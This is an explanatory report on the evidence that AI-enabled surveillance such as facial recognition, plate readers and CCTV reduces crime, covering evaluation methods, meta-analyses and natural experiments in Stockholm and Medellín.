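# Does AI-Enabled State Surveillance Reduce Crime? The Evidence Behind the Privacy-Security Trade-Off

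## What does AI-enabled surveillance do, and how could it reduce crime?

In AI-enabled state surveillance, police and other public bodies use cameras, sensors and databases with software that can automatically pick out a face, a number plate or a sound. Some of the equipment is decades old and only recently gained this software. Police use these systems to find suspects and gather evidence, and in the hope of deterring crime.

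Ministers and police chiefs say that AI-enabled surveillance makes people safer. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the British Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called facial recognition tools "vital to our safety". In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, published by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), the force's head, Sir Mark Rowley, said of the technology that "it works".

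Critics mostly argue that the technology's benefits are unproven or small, rather than nonexistent. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, accepted that facial recognition may affect crime but noted that recorded crime rose in one of the areas where the Met's fixed cameras operate. The technology site The Register calculated that the Met's first 1,000 arrests with live facial recognition made up 0.15% of all arrests in London since 2020, a figure quoted in The Week's *The ethics behind facial recognition vans and policing*. That comparison is a little unfair, since most of the 1,000 arrests date from 2024 or later. The results for London's rail police were clearly poor. They spent £320,000 on scanning more than 500,000 faces and made no arrests directly from it, as Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The criminologist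 Piza (2026), in *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology*, judged that surveillance technology probably played a minimal role in the recent fall in US homicides.

A broader belief, the trade-off claim, underlies the dispute: people can gain personal security only by giving up privacy, and they do gain it when they give privacy up. Mahmood came close to this claim when she said there is "no true liberty" for people too scared of crime to leave their homes, a remark reported in The Independent's *Shabana Mahmood defends rollout of live facial recognition to all police forces* (2026); the campaign group Liberty replied that the government was ignoring the public's fundamental rights. Whether people get security in return is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the equipment does and how police use it.

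### How the technologies work

The simplest system is a street camera (closed-circuit television, or CCTV) that records footage nobody watches unless someone reports a crime. With active monitoring, operators watch live and can send officers. Neither needs machine learning, but manufacturers now build it into cameras. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) describes cameras on sale to British councils that can match faces and that the makers also market as able to detect weapons, "aggressive behaviour" and trespass. The buyer chooses which functions to switch on.

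Facial recognition, by contrast, depends on machine learning throughout. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, sets out the steps. The software finds a face in the video and turns its features into a template, a string of numbers. Developers train the software on large sets of photographs so that two pictures of the same person yield similar numbers. The software then compares the template with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1.

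The system produces an alert only when a score is above a set threshold, which is 0.6 in some British forces. The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines a true alert as one where the person in the video is the person in the watchlist picture. Lowering the threshold flags more people the police want, but also more people they do not want, so an error rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

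Live facial recognition, as British police use it, relies on officers at the scene. When the system issues an alert, an officer on the spot decides what to do and needs reasonable grounds before arresting anyone, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). If there is no match, the system deletes the passer-by's biometric data at once. Watchlists can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, missing people, and registered sex offenders whose court-imposed conditions police want to check. The Met draws up a new list no more than 24 hours before each deployment and deletes it afterwards. It mounts its cameras on vans or, more recently, on lampposts, and turns them on only when officers are present. When Wilding visited a deployment at Hammersmith station, around ten uniformed officers stood by the van.

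Retrospective facial recognition uses the same kind of matching but starts from an image of a past event, perhaps from a doorbell, a phone or a bus camera. Police compare the image with a database of photographs, which in Britain are mostly of people who have been arrested, taken at the time. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, a trained operator checks them, and an investigator weighs any match with the other evidence. The list can be long, and Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages to a man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he ranked 32nd on one.

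Licence plate readers (ALPR in America, ANPR in Britain) photograph passing vehicles and convert the plate into text. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* (Slobogin and Brayne, 2022) explains that the cameras can capture thousands of plates a minute, log the place and time of each, and check them against lists of stolen cars or outstanding warrants. Most commonly, police store the records in case a later investigation needs them. Automatic plate reading predates the current wave of machine learning, which has expanded what the cameras collect. According to *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026), cameras from the American company Flock also track pedestrians and a vehicle's wider "signature", and feed the results into databases that police and private customers can search with AI. In Britain, Wilding found a police AI tool that searches plate records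 for "suspicious" journeys.

Gunshot detectors are microphones, typically installed at 20 to 25 per square mile. A computer works out where a bang came from by comparing when it reached different microphones, which requires no machine learning. Software that now partly uses machine learning then has to tell gunshots from other loud noises. The maker of ShotSpotter, the best-known system, has admitted that fireworks, helicopters and church bells have set off false alerts.

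A real-time crime centre brings camera feeds, number-plate reads and gunshot alerts into one room, where staff use them to direct patrols and help detectives. Some centres also use software that forecasts where crime is likely. The centre is more an organisational change than a new technology, and some of its tools don't use AI.

### How widely police use them

Britain has adopted live facial recognition faster than any other country with good figures. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. Cambridgeshire has since joined them, scanning 56,000 faces in Peterborough (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). Police in Norwich used it for the first time on 21 November (Greatest Hits Radio, *Live Facial Recognition technology deployed in Norwich police operation*), bringing the total to at least 15. Wilding puts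 the number of faces scanned at 8.6 million in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, and the government is paying £11 million to triple the number of vans. Preston and North Tyneside councils each run more than 100 facial recognition cameras.

Retrospective search is even more widespread. According to the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), every force in England and Wales can search the Police National Database, and together they run more than 25,000 searches a month. The official figures for plate readers are several years old. Statewatch's *UK Home Office data protection review of the largest vehicle surveillance system* quotes a government assessment that about 12,700 cameras were sending in some 60 million reads a day.

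Piza reports that 43% of US police agencies have CCTV and 22% have plate readers. Most US agencies are small, and the big ones are far better equipped. In a national survey cited by Slobogin and Brayne, almost two-thirds of agencies with 100 or more officers had plate readers, and about 10% of departments used facial recognition. ShotSpotter covered 110 cities in 2020, and industry estimates suggest that about 300 agencies had real-time crime centres in 2025. Plate readers are spreading quickly. *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US* (Popa, 2026) reports that the country had more than 100,000 Flock cameras by June 2026. That figure may be low, since *Flock Wants The Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (Mazurov, 2026) reported in September on a new map showing more of the company's cameras than were previously known.

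China almost certainly has the most cameras, but the figures for it are less reliable. In 2019, the market research firm IHS Markit forecast that the world would have a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, a little over half of them in China. That forecast is now dated, includes cameras owned by businesses as well as the state, and doesn't show how many are connected to facial recognition.

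### How surveillance could reduce crime

Criminologists class surveillance as situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a possible crime without trying to change the offender's motives. Piza names two ways it could reduce crime, deterrence and apprehension. It helps to separate two kinds of apprehension, because stopping a burglar in the act requires different police work from identifying him a month later.

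Surveillance deters crime when would-be offenders hold back because they think they are more likely to be caught. They have to know about the camera, believe it raises their risk of arrest, and be in a state to weigh that risk. A car thief may be able to do so, but a man in a drunken fight probably can't. A camera that doesn't work can deter people almost as well as one that does, at least until they find out.

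It is less obvious whom live facial recognition should deter. The system produces alerts only for people on the watchlist, so a shoplifter who isn't on it runs no extra risk of an alert by walking past. He may still be deterred, because he may not know this and he can see the officers. British police forces also announce deployments on street signs and social media. The publicity may discourage some offenders, but it also lets wanted people know which street to avoid. If they offend round the corner or the next day instead, the crime has only moved, which criminologists call displacement.

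Surveillance might also interrupt a crime in progress. An operator or a program has to detect the incident while it is happening, and an officer has to be free and close enough to respond. Passive recording cannot do this, but active monitoring sometimes can. In Newark, New Jersey, Piza and colleagues found in 2014 that police took enforcement action at the scene in 33.1% of the crimes that camera operators spotted, compared with 17.0% of those that citizens reported by emergency call. The difference was not significant for violent crimes. A gunshot detector sends an alert only after someone has fired, so at most it can lead to a faster ambulance, fresher evidence or an arrest nearby before the next shooting.

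Later arrest and conviction depend less on speed than on usable footage. The camera must have pointed the right way, and someone must retrieve the footage before the system overwrites it. Facial recognition works poorly on blurred or low-resolution images, and a search can succeed only if the offender's photograph is already in the database. Police then need evidence beyond the match to support a charge. When these conditions are met, an arrest can follow quickly. South Wales Police searched with images from CCTV, including a camera on a bus, and within 48 hours arrested a man who had followed a woman off that bus and attacked her. He received a life sentence. The Home Office offers several such cases, but none shows how long the police would have taken to find the offender without the software, or whether they would have found him at all.

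Solving a crime does not prevent that crime, so a rise in the clearance rate (the share of recorded crimes that police count as solved) reduces crime only if it deters other offenders or puts those who are caught in custody.

Supporters of facial recognition rely most heavily on the argument that it reduces crime by taking offenders off the streets. One man whom police identified by retrospective search admitted to burgling 79 properties and went to prison for just over seven years. If he would otherwise have continued at a similar pace, his sentence prevented many burglaries. The argument holds only if the people caught are prolific or dangerous, the courts imprison or otherwise restrain them, and nobody takes their place. The last condition is doubtful for drug dealing. Cases from the police's own publicity give the argument mixed support. The Met describes a man wanted for aggravated burglary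 who was stopped after a live alert and received a suspended sentence. The Home Office describes a thief identified with a facial recognition phone app who also received a suspended sentence and has since been charged with further thefts. Theft was the most common offence in Wilding's analysis of arrests from facial recognition, but a count of arrests by offence cannot show whether the people arrested were prolific shoplifters or minor offenders.

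### What ordinary cameras can tell us about AI

Researchers have studied street cameras far more thoroughly than the other technologies listed, with three systematic reviews since 2002. Slobogin and Brayne found the effectiveness of police surveillance technologies in general "largely unstudied". Much of the argument about AI therefore has to rely on the older literature, and there is a fair case for this. Webster (2026), the commissioner who oversees surveillance cameras in England and Wales, observed in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* that facial recognition, behaviour detection and plate reading all start from a surveillance camera. An AI-enabled camera also has to reduce crime in the same ways as an older one, by deterring offenders or bringing an officer, and it may look the same to the person standing under it.

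An operator can follow only a few screens, while software can monitor every feed all night. Camera research finds reductions in crime with active monitoring but little or none with passive recording. AI might therefore make thousands of passive cameras work more like monitored ones, in which case the average result for old cameras would understate what new ones can do. But monitoring presumably helps because someone responds, so extra alerts are of little use to a police force with few officers free to act on them. Piza found two studies in which plate readers or gunshot detectors were the only addition to the cameras, with no extra patrols or lighting, and crime did not fall significantly in either.

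AI can also help police identify strangers. An ordinary camera gives police a picture of a stranger, and a face search may give them a name. This could raise the actual risk of arrest well above the levels in the camera studies, but only for people whose photographs the police hold, and it would deter only those who knew about it. Piza warns against assuming that findings about preventing crime with cameras also apply to solving it, because few rigorous studies have tested whether cameras help solve crimes.

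The street cameras in the older studies generally stayed up day and night, while a facial recognition van comes for a few hours with a team of officers. Any fall in crime around the van could be due to the officers, and evidence on permanent cameras is a poor guide to the van's effect, which it could overstate or understate. The Home Office has funded a national evaluation of facial recognition's effect on crime. That work was still under way in December 2025, a month before ministers announced that facial recognition would be extended to every force in England and Wales.

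## How can researchers tell whether surveillance reduced crime?

To find out whether a camera reduced crime, researchers need to know how much crime there would have been without it. They can't observe this counterfactual, so they estimate it, usually from places that didn't get a camera. Credible comparisons are hard to make, according to the National Research Council's *Improving Evaluation of Anticrime Programs* (2005).

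### Why a fall in crime proves little on its own

Police and councils tend to put cameras where crime has recently been high, and crime in those places is likely to fall afterwards even if the cameras do nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If 100 identical streets each average 20 robberies a year, the ten worst streets in any one year will have about 28 each by chance. If the council then puts cameras on those ten, robberies there will probably drop back to about 20 each the next year, a fall of more than a quarter that the cameras did not cause.

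The error can also hide a real benefit. Suppose a new nightclub causes a rise in assaults and the council responds by installing cameras. If the club keeps getting busier, assaults may keep rising even if the cameras prevent some of them. Economists call camera placement endogenous when it depends on things that also affect crime. Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, warned that endogenous placement can bias results in either direction. The rise in recorded crime that Wilding noted in one area with the Met's fixed cameras is therefore weak evidence against them, just as a fall would be weak evidence in their favour.

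Crime may also be falling everywhere. In Sutton, south London, vehicle crime fell by 57% in three car parks in the year after they got cameras, but it also fell by 36% and 40% in two wider comparison areas. Relative to those areas, vehicle crime in the car parks fell by only about 30%. *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (Welsh and Farrington, 2008), a systematic review of camera studies, describes the Sutton case. Welsh and Farrington obtained 92 evaluations and excluded 48, mostly because they had no control area. Many of the excluded evaluations reported a fall in crime.

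### Comparing places with and without cameras

Suppose recorded crimes fall from 200 to 160 in an area that gets cameras, and from 100 to 95 in a control area that doesn't (the numbers are invented). Crime fell by 20% in the camera area, but it also fell by 5% in the control area, so without cameras the camera area might have had 190 crimes. It had 160, about 16% fewer.

The main camera reviews express this as a relative effect size, or RES. If a and b are the crimes before and after in the camera area, and c and d are the crimes before and after in the control area, then:

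RES = (a × d) / (b × c) = (200 × 95) / (160 × 100) = 1.19

A relative effect size (RES) of 1 means no effect, and a higher value means the camera area did better than the control area. Dividing 1 by the RES gives the share of expected crime that still happened. Here that share is 84%, which corresponds to the 16% fall.

Some researchers call this figure an odds ratio, a term Wilson (2022) considers a misnomer in *The Relative Incident Rate Ratio Effect Size for Count-Based Impact Evaluations*. Odds compare the number of people who had something happen to them with the number who didn't, and nobody can count the crimes that didn't happen. The label affects how results are converted into percentages. The largest review of cameras, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), found an average RES of 1.14. The trade press reported this as a 13% fall in crime, for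 instance in Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) treated the same 1.14 as an odds ratio and reported a 10.1% fall. The 13% figure is closer, since 1 divided by 1.14 gives a fall of about 12%.

The 16% fall in the invented example could easily be due to chance. Welsh and Farrington start from a standard formula in which the variance of the logarithm of the RES is 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d. For the example, this gives a 95% confidence interval from a 41% fall to a 19% rise. The formula assumes that crimes are independent, but they aren't, because one burglar may commit dozens. Welsh and Farrington therefore increase the variance, roughly doubling it for a typical camera study. The increase is smaller when the counts are small, and in the example it widens the interval to between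 a 43% fall and a 25% rise.

The statistician Paul Marchant thinks such adjustments are much too small. His paper *Failing To Measure Any Effect Of Increased Lighting On Crime*, part of a dispute with the same two reviewers over street lighting, compares treating crimes as independent to counting a cold patient's sneezes instead of counting patients. He used yearly swings in crime in areas without new lights to estimate that the variance should be around 15 times the simple figure. That is probably too high for this purpose, because some of each swing comes from citywide trends, which affect both the camera area and the control area and cancel out in the ratio. But with only one area of each kind, a researcher can't measure how much their crime trends would normally diverge, or tell how large the adjustment should be.

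Marchant's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the comparison areas in the lighting studies always had less crime to begin with, so regression to the mean could still make the treated areas look successful. The invented example has the same weakness, because one area starts with 200 crimes and the other with 100. Pooling dozens of such studies reduces random error but does not remove this bias.

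### How the research designs compare

The table lists study designs from weakest to strongest. The order in the middle is loose because one study can combine several of these designs. "Natural experiment" describes how the cameras came to be placed, while difference-in-differences and instrumental variables are ways of analysing the data.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
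| No control area | Very little | Regression to the mean, general trends, anything else that changed |
| Matched control area | Trends that affect both areas equally | Local events, or a camera area chosen at its peak |
| Difference-in-differences with staggered installation | Lasting differences between places, and most one-off coincidences | Places whose crime was already moving differently |
| Instrumental variable | Bias from endogenous placement, if the instrument is valid | An instrument that affects crime by another route, or barely predicts where cameras go |
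| Natural experiment | Officials choosing sites by their crime trend | An allocation that only looks accidental |
| Randomised trial | Systematic differences between the groups at the start | Chance differences in small trials, and crime moving into the control areas |

The criminologist Ratcliffe regards results without a comparison group as suspect or at best interesting. But the comparison is only reliable if the groups are well matched. Gill and Spriggs, who evaluated 13 British camera schemes for the Home Office in 2005, admitted that they had trouble finding suitable controls. Alexandrie reports that crime fell substantially in six of their areas, but that only two of the falls were statistically significant, and other changes might explain one of those. Crime rose in the other seven areas. An extract in EDRi's *Recommended reading* shows that Gill and Spriggs didn't blame the cameras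 for the rises, because seasonal swings, national trends or other local initiatives could have caused them.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in crime in places that got cameras with the change in places that didn't. The worked example is the simplest version. The method is more convincing when a city installs its cameras over months or years, since each place can serve as a control until it gets its own camera. A single coincidence, such as the arrest of one prolific gang, is then unlikely to explain the whole result. But with staggered installation, if the effect grows over time, the standard regression can estimate it wrongly, because it partly uses places that already have cameras as controls for places that get them later.

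This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that crime in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the cameras. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can compare the groups in the months before installation. If crime at the future camera sites was already getting worse relative to the other sites, the comparison is unsound. In *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2020), Gómez, Mejía and Tobón studied Medellín, Colombia. They estimated the gap between future camera sites and control sites in each period before the cameras arrived, then tested whether all the gaps could be zero. They found no sign of a difference (p = 0.82, where a value below 0.05 would have been a warning). Passing this test makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. Noisy data can hide a divergence, and trends that matched before installation can separate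 afterwards, for example if the police start extra patrols on the day the cameras go live.

"The same amount" can mean the same number of crimes or the same percentage. In the invented example, the cameras prevented 35 crimes if both areas would otherwise have lost the same number, and 30 if they would have lost the same percentage. The criminologist Wheeler works through a similar table, in which crimes fall from 50 to 30 in the treated area and from 60 to 55 in the control area. The two methods give nearly the same result there, 15 and about 16 crimes prevented, because the areas started at similar levels. This is another reason to choose control areas with about as much crime as the camera area.

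An instrumental variable is something that influences where cameras go but affects crime only through the cameras. Suppose a city saves money by putting cameras where fibre-optic cable already runs. Researchers could then compare crime on streets with and without cable, which avoids relying on camera locations the city chose because of crime. This works only if the cable has no other connection with crime. If it mostly runs under busy shopping streets, the comparison is biased. No statistical test can fully rule out such a connection.

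SNS's *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime* (2024) explains that researchers can seldom assign cameras at random, so they often look for circumstances that resemble random assignment. In Medellín, the order in which cameras went up at the chosen sites depended on permits and power connections instead of a crime ranking. Studies of Stockholm's underground and Montevideo's streets also rely on the timing of installation. Readers have to judge whether that timing was unrelated to crime, which takes some knowledge of the local bureaucracy.

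A randomised trial uses a lottery to choose which places get surveillance. This also prevents people from choosing the areas they favour. Ratcliffe has met police commanders who all but demanded that a programme being tested go to their preferred area. Alexandrie searched the literature in 2017 and found only two randomised trials of cameras, one in commuter car parks and one in shops. Facial recognition vans would be easier to randomise than fixed cameras because police already move them around. A force could list suitable high streets and draw lots to decide which ones get a van on a given day.

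Even a randomised trial can only test what police put in place. In Coventry, car parks got better lighting, fresh paint and fencing along with their cameras, so comparing them with a car park that got none of these can't show which of them worked. According to Gaffney and colleagues, only 36 of the 76 evaluations in the 2019 review tested cameras alone. To separate the effect of a facial recognition van from that of its officers, a trial would need some streets with the van and its team, some with the same number of officers and no van, and some with neither.

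The Niskanen Center's *What is gold standard evidence anyway* describes an analysis of published papers that looked for selective reporting in randomised trials and the designs ranked just below them. Selective reporting tends to leave an unusual number of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. After accounting for journal and field, difference-in-differences studies showed no more of this clustering than randomised trials. Instrumental-variable studies showed more, mainly those with weak instruments. The analysis can't show whether the trends in any particular difference-in-differences study were really parallel.

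### What should researchers count?

Most studies count crimes recorded by the police, and cameras can change that count without changing the amount of crime. Operators spot fights that nobody would have reported, and victims may be more willing to report crimes if they think there is footage. In Cambridge, recorded crime fell by 14% in the city centre after it got 30 cameras, but by 27% in a control area without any. Taken literally, these figures mean that the cameras raised crime by about 18%. Yet in surveys, the share of people who said they had been victims rose by three percentage points in both areas. Welsh and Farrington concluded that the cameras may have had no effect on crime but led to more reporting or recording.

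Researchers can also check police figures against hospital records. In a study of several British towns, Sivarajasingam and colleagues found that police recorded more violence after cameras were installed, which on its own would have suggested that the cameras had failed, but emergency departments treated fewer assault injuries. The researchers argued that officers were learning of more fights and reaching them sooner, before anyone was badly hurt.

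Arrests are a poor substitute for either source because they measure police activity, which can rise or fall when crime falls. Cameras may increase arrests by helping police catch people, or reduce them by deterring crime. An arrest on an old warrant also adds to the count without showing that any crime was prevented.

The clearance rate also depends on police effort. Detectives may spend more hours on cases with footage and fewer on the rest, which would raise the rate for crimes on camera and lower it for others. The rate can also rise when police solve no more cases than before. If burglaries drop from 100 to 80 a year and police solve ten each year, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

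The study area's boundaries and the length of the follow-up also affect the answer. In the 2008 review, cameras on British housing estates covered between 9% and 87% of the area that researchers counted as treated. At 9%, even a large effect within view of the cameras would barely change the estate's total. Follow-up periods in the 2019 review ranged from 2 to 60 months, with an average of about 17. In Hartlepool, car parks with cameras did much better than those without, but the evaluator, Tilley, found that their advantage in car thefts clearly shrank over time, which a shorter study would have missed.

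Studies of rare crimes need much larger samples. The reviews accept a study if each area had at least 20 crimes before the cameras were installed, a minimum that Welsh and Farrington called "probably too low". By their simple formula, a study of one camera area and one control area needs more than 500 crimes in each to distinguish a 16% fall from chance. To show that homicides had halved, it would need about 40 in each area beforehand. Even at Medellín's 2012 rate of 52 homicides per 100,000 residents, an area would need some 77,000 people to have that many in a year. A study of a few streets that finds no effect on homicide is therefore very weak evidence that cameras don't reduce it.

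### Has the crime only moved?

Displacement can make useless cameras look effective. Suppose that, in the invented example, offenders driven out of the camera area committed 10 of the 95 crimes in the control area. Without the cameras, the control area would have had 85 crimes, a fall of 15%. If crime in the camera area would also have fallen by 15% without them, that area would have had 170 crimes instead of 160. The cameras would then have moved ten crimes to the control area and prevented none, but the standard calculation would still show a 16% fall. Diffusion of benefits causes the opposite error: if offenders also stay away from the control area, the cameras look less effective than they are.

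Researchers usually account for spillover by measuring crime in three areas: one with cameras, one next to it, and a control further away. *Burnley CCTV Evaluation*, by Armitage, Smyth and Pease, compared police beats in a Lancashire town this way. Crime fell by 28% in the beats with cameras and by 1% in the adjoining beats, and rose by 10% in the rest of the police division. Armitage and colleagues concluded that some of the benefit had spread to the adjoining beats. The estimated effect of the cameras is a 27% reduction in crime if the adjoining beats are the control, and a 35% reduction if the rest of the division is. Welsh and Farrington thought the adjoining beats were more comparable to those with cameras, but they were also the most likely to have benefited from the cameras nearby.

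Displaced crime is much harder to detect when it scatters. Gómez and colleagues give the example of a block that loses two crimes a month to the eight blocks around it. Each of those blocks gains one crime every four months, too few to notice among the normal ups and downs. Failing to detect displacement is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Researchers can look at the whole city instead, but only the Montevideo study did so among the seven that Alexandrie reviewed. A city's total crime also changes for many reasons, and there is no obvious control to compare it with. Moving to another place is only one of the six kinds of displacement that Welsh and Farrington list. Offenders may also change their timing, method, victims or type of crime, or other offenders may replace them.

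### Do weak studies and interested evaluators find bigger effects?

Less rigorous studies of surveillance seem more likely to report a benefit. Welsh, Peel and colleagues (2011), in *Research Design Influence on Study Outcomes in Crime and Justice*, compared 136 evaluations of surveillance in public places and found a fairly weak but statistically significant inverse correlation between rigour and reported benefit (−0.175, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). None of the evaluations was a randomised trial, and more than 55% had no comparable control area, so the comparison was between poor designs and somewhat better ones.

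But studies with better methods sometimes find larger effects. Welsh and Farrington found an average fall in crime of 7% in city centres, which was not statistically significant. The natural experiments in Alexandrie's review that measured total crime found falls of 24% to 28% on city streets and at urban underground stations. Alexandrie suggests that older studies may have understated the effect because cameras were installed where crime was rising. But the newer studies also covered better cameras, in other countries, and often with police nearby, so research design may explain only part of the difference.

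Reviews also vary in quality. Gaffney and colleagues rated the 2019 review "low" on a standard checklist, partly because it had no table describing the studies and didn't assess each one's risk of bias, but they still considered it the best evidence available. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, the 2019 review also had much looser entry rules than Alexandrie's. It accepted any study with a reasonable control area and included 76, while Alexandrie's included seven.

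Evaluators may also want a particular answer. Skinns, in *Crime reduction, diffusion and displacement*, argued that an independent evaluator must at least have no stake in the outcome. Many camera studies don't meet that standard. One of the three people behind the favourable Burnley study worked for the borough council. Alexandrie was research director of Security for Business and Society, a Swedish organisation. The Home Office helped pay for the 2008 review after spending heavily on cameras, and it has a similar stake in the facial recognition evaluation it is funding.

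It is less clear how much this distorts the results. Across criminology, trials run by a programme's developers have tended to report larger effects than trials run by outsiders. But among 42 evaluations of policing strategies, effects were no larger where the researchers were more involved in running the programme. Close involvement may help, because researchers can make sure that police carry out the plan. Outsiders can also have an incentive to find that a popular scheme doesn't work, since debunking it attracts attention. Farrington, who co-wrote several of the main camera reviews, also led the Cambridge study, one of the least favourable to cameras.

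Publishing the data would protect against bias better than judging evaluators' motives. The relative effect size is calculated from just four crime counts, so anyone can check it if evaluators release them. Welsh and Farrington couldn't get these counts for three of the 44 studies that met their standards, despite repeated attempts.

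## Do public cameras reduce crime?

On average, public cameras reduce crime modestly. They seem to reduce theft more than violence, and they work much better in some places than in others. Reviewers often attribute the variation between places to whether anyone is watching the cameras, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks.

### Britain's first wave of cameras

Britain adopted street cameras early and on a large scale. Piza and colleagues report that it had about 100 camera systems in 1990 and more than four million cameras less than two decades later. Few officials waited for evidence that cameras worked, and in 1999 the criminologist Pease, who co-wrote the favourable Burnley evaluation, complained of a "headlong rush" to install them.

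Gill and Spriggs evaluated 13 camera schemes that the Home Office had helped to fund, and the results were mostly disappointing. The police figures were not encouraging, and surveys of victims showed no significant change in crime, according to Alexandrie.

Some of these schemes were so badly planned that they are a poor test of what cameras can do. Gaffney and colleagues summarise the problems. Because the government offered money specifically for cameras, councils bid for it without a clear purpose or much thought about alternatives. Planners chose camera positions in winter and found in summer that leaves blocked the view. In several schemes, the cameras performed poorly at night. Control rooms often had no direct line to the police, so operators who saw a crime had to dial 999, and their calls got no priority.

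Installing cameras more densely did not reliably reduce crime. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* notes that schemes did better when their cameras covered more of the target area. Car parks may explain part of that pattern, because they are small, easy to cover, and the only setting where Gill and Spriggs found convincing falls in crime.

### What 76 evaluations show together

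The 2019 review by Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas covers 40 years of research. The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention commissioned the review and published a version of it, *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2018), that included 80 studies. The 2019 article combined the results of 76 studies, 34 from Britain and 24 from the United States.

The table shows the review's relative effect sizes converted to percentages. A minus sign means less crime than would be expected without cameras, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

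| Group of evaluations | Number | Average change in crime | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | −13% | −18% to −7% |
| Car parks | 8 | −37% | −58% to −5% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | −14% | −25% to −2% |
| Property crime | 22 | −14% | −24% to −2% |
| Drug crime | 6 | −20% | −35% to −1% |
| Violent crime | 29 | −5% | −14% to +5% |
| Active monitoring | 54 | −15% | −21% to −7% |
| Passive recording | At most 22 | −2% | −7% to +5% |
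| Cameras alone | 36 | −8% | −15% to +1% |
| Cameras and one other measure | 26 | −7% | −15% to +2% |
| Cameras and several other measures | 14 | −34% | −47% to −18% |
| Britain | 34 | −21% | −29% to −11% |

The overall average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular town because, by the review's measure, 86% of the variation between evaluations reflects real differences rather than chance. Crime fell by an average of 12% in residential areas, though only five of the 16 evaluations there individually found a significant fall. In town and city centres, the most common setting, the average effect was not significant. Seven of those 33 evaluations found a significant fall, three a significant rise, and 23 were inconclusive. None of the four evaluations on public transport found a significant effect, but four is too few to conclude much.

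The review's figures are too imprecise to rule out a reduction in violence, though it is often summarised as showing that cameras don't reduce it. The range for violent crime runs from a 14% fall to a 5% rise, which just includes the average fall for property crime. Cameras may also alert police to more fights, which would hide a real reduction in a study based on police records. Still, with 29 evaluations, a large reduction should have shown up in the average. Piza notes that the few studies that found a drop in serious violence combined cameras with directed patrols or better lighting.

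The 20% fall in drug crime is one of the least reliable results in the table. It comes from six evaluations, and its range extends almost to zero. Drug deals seldom have a victim who calls the police, so recorded drug crime depends heavily on how many people officers search. A fall could mean that dealers left, that they moved out of view, or that officers searched fewer people.

Displacement was uncommon. Of the 50 evaluations that could test for it, six found that crime had moved nearby, while 15 found that nearby areas also benefited, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Like all such studies, these would have missed crime that scattered thinly over a wide area.

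Newer research has found similar results. Piza's 2026 review covered 12 controlled evaluations published after 2019, six of which found significant falls in crime. If cameras never worked, six such results in 12 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, so the findings suggest some real effect, unless many unsuccessful evaluations went unpublished. But in four of the six, the police or the city had also added patrols, lighting or signs.

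### What happened in five cities?

Natural experiments deal better with the problem that officials put cameras where crime is high. The best-known one was on the Stockholm underground, which had no station cameras before 2006 and had them in every station by the end of 2008. Priks's *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* compares stations that already had cameras with those still waiting. The order of installation depended partly on how long each permit took, from 48 to 184 days. The transport authority said that no rise in crime had prompted the programme and that nothing else was introduced with it.

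Crime fell by about 25% at the 17 stations in the city centre, or almost three crimes a month at an average station, but did not fall at the 80 stations further out. Priks suggests that this is because organised pickpockets work where the crowds are and because guards can reach a central station sooner, though the data were not enough to separate the two explanations.

Pickpocketing in the central stations fell by more than 20%, while assaults and drug offences did not change. This is what one would expect if cameras deter people who plan their crimes. Robbery seemed to fall by about 60%, but the data included only 271 robberies, and the result disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The main estimate of 25% is also uncertain, since it roughly halved when Priks gave busier stations more weight.

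Some of the crime moved just outside the stations, where cameras were not allowed. Priks estimates that the cameras prevented about 575 crimes a year inside the central stations and pushed about 75 of them into the surrounding area. Gómez and colleagues, summarizing the Stockholm study, write that most property crime was displaced, with increases of up to 300%. The 300% figure is correct but misleading, because so few pickpockets had worked outside the stations before that the increase amounted to about 12 extra incidents a year.

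Gómez and colleagues studied 448 cameras that Medellín installed between May 2013 and April 2015. They divided the surrounding neighbourhoods into squares 70 metres wide and counted a square as covered if a working camera stood within 120 metres, about as far as the operators could see clearly. Reported crime in the covered squares fell by 19%, or about 67 crimes a month in total. To check that this wasn't luck, they repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly shuffled camera locations. The result for the real locations was at the extreme end of the shuffled results. The researchers found no clear sign that crime had moved nearby.

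In Medellín, violent crime, defined as homicide and assault, fell by 26%, more than property crime did. This would be an important exception to the general pattern, but it needs confirmation. Alexandrie reviewed a 2017 version of the same study and reported that it gave no evidence of a fall in violent crime as a whole. The result may therefore depend on how the researchers chose to count crimes.

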